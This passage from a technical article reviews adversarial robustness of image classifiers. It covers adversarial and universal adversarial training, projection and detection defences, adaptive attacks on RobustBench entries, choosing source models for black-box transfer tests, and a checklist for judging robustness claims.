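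The zeros fit gradient masking, in which perturbations that would fool the model still exist but the gradient at an image no longer points towards them, so those images were not necessarily safe. A version of the model trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other networks to the training data, was more robust. Only a small fraction of its images lay near a large adversarial space.

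Adversarial training targets robust accuracy. The best entry in the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 has 73.71% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, and was adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% at the same perturbation limit for a vision transformer that is not on that leaderboard.

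*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages results over the 30 robust ImageNet models that RobustBench lists at ℓ∞ 4/255. The best models do much better than this average. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 11.4 points above the previous record.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Standard WideResNet-28-10 (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
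| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Top RobustBench entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Mean of 30 robust models (Bunzel) | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Attacks fool the standard CIFAR-10 network on every image it classifies correctly. The top robust entry classifies 93.68% of images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack, so attacks fool it on about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right. This improvement would remain even if the robust network's adversarial space, V(r), contained every direction in the standard network's, V(s).

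Robust models are still less accurate than standard ones on clean images. Bunzel compared robust models with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The size of a learned space is not obviously related to this loss.

### Training against a learned space

A defender who has learned V(s) might train a new model on perturbations drawn from it. The nearest tested method is universal adversarial training, which replaces the separate perturbation for each image with a single one for the whole dataset. The trainer wants to

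minimise over θ the maximum of { average over i of L(θ, xi + δ, yi) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Choi and Farnia credit this objective to Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues' *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), and write that training with it leads to classifiers that are robust to universal perturbations. This is a weaker property than ordinary robustness, because an attacker who must use one δ on every image has fewer options than one who can choose any perturbation from a space containing δ, who in turn has fewer than an unrestricted attacker. A model that withstands every per-image attack also withstands both restricted kinds, but a model that withstands universal attacks may still fail against per-image ones.

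The training is also limited by how well it searches for δ. Choi and Farnia attacked a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, whose ℓ2 length was 10% of an average image's. A gradient-based search for a universal perturbation cut accuracy from 92.4% to 44.7%. Their own method cut it to 11.3%. It uses the direction along which the loss gradients of the training images are strongest overall and lets the attacker choose the strength for each image.

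Most of that improvement came from the direction, since the same direction still cut accuracy to 15.5% when the strength was fixed for all images. A fixed direction at a fixed strength is a universal perturbation, so the gradient-based search had missed one much stronger than those it found. A network trained using that search could end up resisting the perturbations the search found and few others.

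Blocking one pattern may also leave a network open to nearly perpendicular ones that work just as well. On ImageNet, the gradient-based universal perturbations for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had a cosine of 0.00, yet each fooled the other network more than 60% of the time.

If the trainer uses several directions but keeps V(s) fixed, the simplest way for the network to resist large perturbations in V(s) is to stop responding to those directions, which leaves its response to all others unchanged. The trainer would therefore have to relearn V(s) as the network changes, just as adversarial training recomputes its perturbations. Choi and Farnia mention training against attacks confined to a low-dimensional space only as a possible extension of their work.

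The only measurement is a small one, from a LeNet that Frecon and colleagues trained to resist dictionary attacks. On a test set of probably 128 images, attacks with ten directions fooled this network on eight fewer images than their ordinary LeNet, and attacks with fifteen directions fooled it on two fewer. The benefit is too small to separate from sampling error, and we can't tell from it what a larger network or a relearned space would do.

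### A game the classifier can win

Choi and Farnia prove that a defender can thwart any universal perturbation δ in a game where the attacker picks δ first and the defender then picks the best classifier from a set F. They assume that F is closed under shifts of the input, meaning that if F contains f(x), it also contains f(x + b) for every fixed b.

The classifier's best response is to subtract δ. If g(x) = f(x − δ), then g(x + δ) = f(x), so g has the same loss on the perturbed images as f has on the clean ones. The lowest loss the classifier can reach is therefore the same for every δ, including δ = 0.

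A network whose first layer is fully connected satisfies the assumption, because that layer computes Wx + c and can absorb a shift b by changing c to c + Wb. An ordinary convolutional layer adds the same constant at every position, so it can't absorb an arbitrary pattern unless the designer inserts a subtraction before it. Clipping images to the valid range would also make the reply inexact.

Subtracting δ stops working once the attacker can leave some images unaltered. On those images, g computes f(x − δ), as if someone had applied the opposite perturbation. No single subtraction works for both altered and unaltered images.

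For attackers who keep to shared directions but choose the strength for each image, Choi and Farnia prove that a stable solution can exist. They replace the loss by an approximation based on its gradients, and the classifier then has to minimise

(average clean loss) + η · ‖G‖²,

where G has one row for each training image's gradient, up to a scaling factor, ‖G‖ is its largest singular value, and η sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is largest when many images share a strong gradient direction. If the largest singular value occurs at most r times at every optimum, and a certain set of matrices is convex and compact, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker always draws a direction from one fixed r-dimensional space.

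A defender can undo a fixed pattern by subtracting it, but withstanding a space of directions requires making the network less sensitive to them. The theorem is about what can exist in the approximate game. It does not show that trained networks reach the equilibrium, or that the attack often succeeds once they do.

### Removing or detecting the space's component

A more direct defence removes the part of every input that lies in V. If P projects onto V, the defended model is g(x) = f(x − Px). A perturbation δ in V satisfies Pδ = δ, so

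(x + δ) − P(x + δ) = x − Px,

and the perturbation disappears completely. Clipping weakens this guarantee, because it can push a perturbation out of V.

Projecting out adversarial directions also removes useful signal. For a linear classifier with weights w, the best adversarial direction is w. Projecting it out sets ⟨w, x⟩ to zero for every image x, so the classifier gives them all the same answer. Deep networks don't lose all the useful signal this way, but Jetley and colleagues found that the directions in which networks are most vulnerable are also the ones they use to classify.

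Removing V(r) could do more harm than removing V(s). In the two-feature example, the standard model's score was a + 5b and the robust model used only a. An image with a = 0.4 and b = 0.01 is 0.088 from the standard model's boundary. If the defender removes the reliable feature, a, the standard model is left with only the brittle one. Its score falls to 5b, and a change of 0.01 in b is enough to flip the prediction.

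An attacker who knows about the projection can work around it by attacking g instead of f. Suppose V captures 30% of the squared length of the model's gradient. A perturbation of the same size then has √0.7, or 84%, of its original effect, so the attacker needs one only about 20% larger to compensate. To double the required perturbation, V would have to capture 75% of the squared length, and removing that much would probably cause a severe loss of useful signal.

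We have no measured results for projecting out a learned adversarial space. The closest evidence comes from defences that rebuild images from dictionaries of image patches. *Denoising Dictionary Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that this improved accuracy on perturbed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for two attacks. However, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) finds that earlier dictionary-learning defences are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. It proposes a version built into the network's convolutional layers and reports that it is more robust than the leading models it was compared with.

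A defence's apparent gain can disappear when the attack is adapted to it, as the RobustBench leaderboard shows. MeanSparse is an add-on that discards small variations in a trained network's internal features. It raised the top CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When attackers replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation while computing gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. On another base model, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but it fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack.

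A defender could instead try to detect attacks by measuring how much of an input lies in V, but this is hard when perturbations are small. A plain grey CIFAR-10 image, with every value at 0.5, has an ℓ2 length of about 28, and its component in a random 100-dimensional space has length about 5. A perturbation of length 0.5 can change the length of that component by at most 0.5. The detector can pick up this change only if clean images vary by much less along the same directions.

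Published detectors have used local dimension instead. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around a point, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a plane, doubling the distance gives about four times as many neighbours, and in ten dimensions about 1,024 times as many. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) trains a detector on these estimates for clean, noisy and adversarial images.

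*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) tested this detector on adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Earlier work had shown that such examples can get past a detector trained on low-confidence ones. Training this detector on a mixture of confidence levels led to poor detection at every level. The detector was also ineffective against high-confidence examples transferred from another network, even when it was trained on examples from the same attack at the same confidence. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by pushing images further past the decision boundary.

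### Choosing source models for black-box tests

To test how well its model withstands transferred attacks, an organisation must choose which source models to use. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that it is infeasible to test every possible source or to map where the models' adversarial subspaces overlap. They propose choosing some sources that resemble the target and some that don't, in the hope of covering different subspaces.

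Cox and Bunzel measure resemblance between networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same images through two networks and checks whether the same pairs of images come out similar in both. The score runs from 0 to 1, and most convolutional architectures score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds near the ends of that range, about 0.55 for similar sources and 0.35 for dissimilar ones. They recommend at least three sources, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. A regression would then estimate the overall risk.

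Cox and Bunzel report no experiments that test this proposal, and they don't discuss robust models as sources. They cite *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* for the idea that adversarial training may not move decision boundaries, but that idea does not hold for networks trained at larger budgets.

The transfer results for slightly robust sources are a good reason to include one in the test set. Choosing sources by CKA alone might miss it, since a robust network could have a mid-range score and still be the strongest source. If attack containment holds, a tester with query access should also fit coefficients inside V(r), because applying perturbations unchanged would understate what an attacker with the same access can do.

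RobustBench records a case in which perturbations computed on a robust network exposed a weakness in a defence built on it. The defence added a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that processes features by solving an equation, to an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, the combined model had 71.28% robust accuracy, compared with 66.58% for the original network. When the evaluators also tried perturbations computed on the original network, the figure fell to 64.20%, so the combined model was less robust than the original.

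Testers can check whether their sources cover different weaknesses by measuring the share of images on which at least one source fools the target. They don't need to map any subspaces. Suppose three sources succeed on 30%, 25% and 20% of images. If the combined share is 32%, the sources are nearly redundant. If it is 60%, each succeeds on many images where the others fail, and a fourth source might well add more.

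### A checklist for claims about closed or inherited spaces

1. Ask what the claim compares. "The robust model inherits the space" could refer to directions or to successful attacks, and the two need different evidence.
2. Look for the norm and the budget, and preferably results at several of each. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, uses five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, five ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 2, and four ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10.
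3. If the claim is that a defence closes a space, check that someone relearned the space on the defended model and also ran an unrestricted attack. Failure inside the old space alone is weak evidence.
4. Check that the attack accounts for every part of the defence, and compare the result with the same model without the defence.
5. Be suspicious if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, which suggests masked gradients. *Auto-ART* screens for a gap between the two, with a threshold of 0.15.
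6. Look for transferred attacks from the undefended version of the model and from a slightly robust one.
7. If the claim is that a space is inherited, ask for the same attack inside random, low-frequency and independently learned standard spaces of equal dimension.
8. Compare clean accuracy with that of a standard model of the same architecture, especially if the defence discards part of the image.
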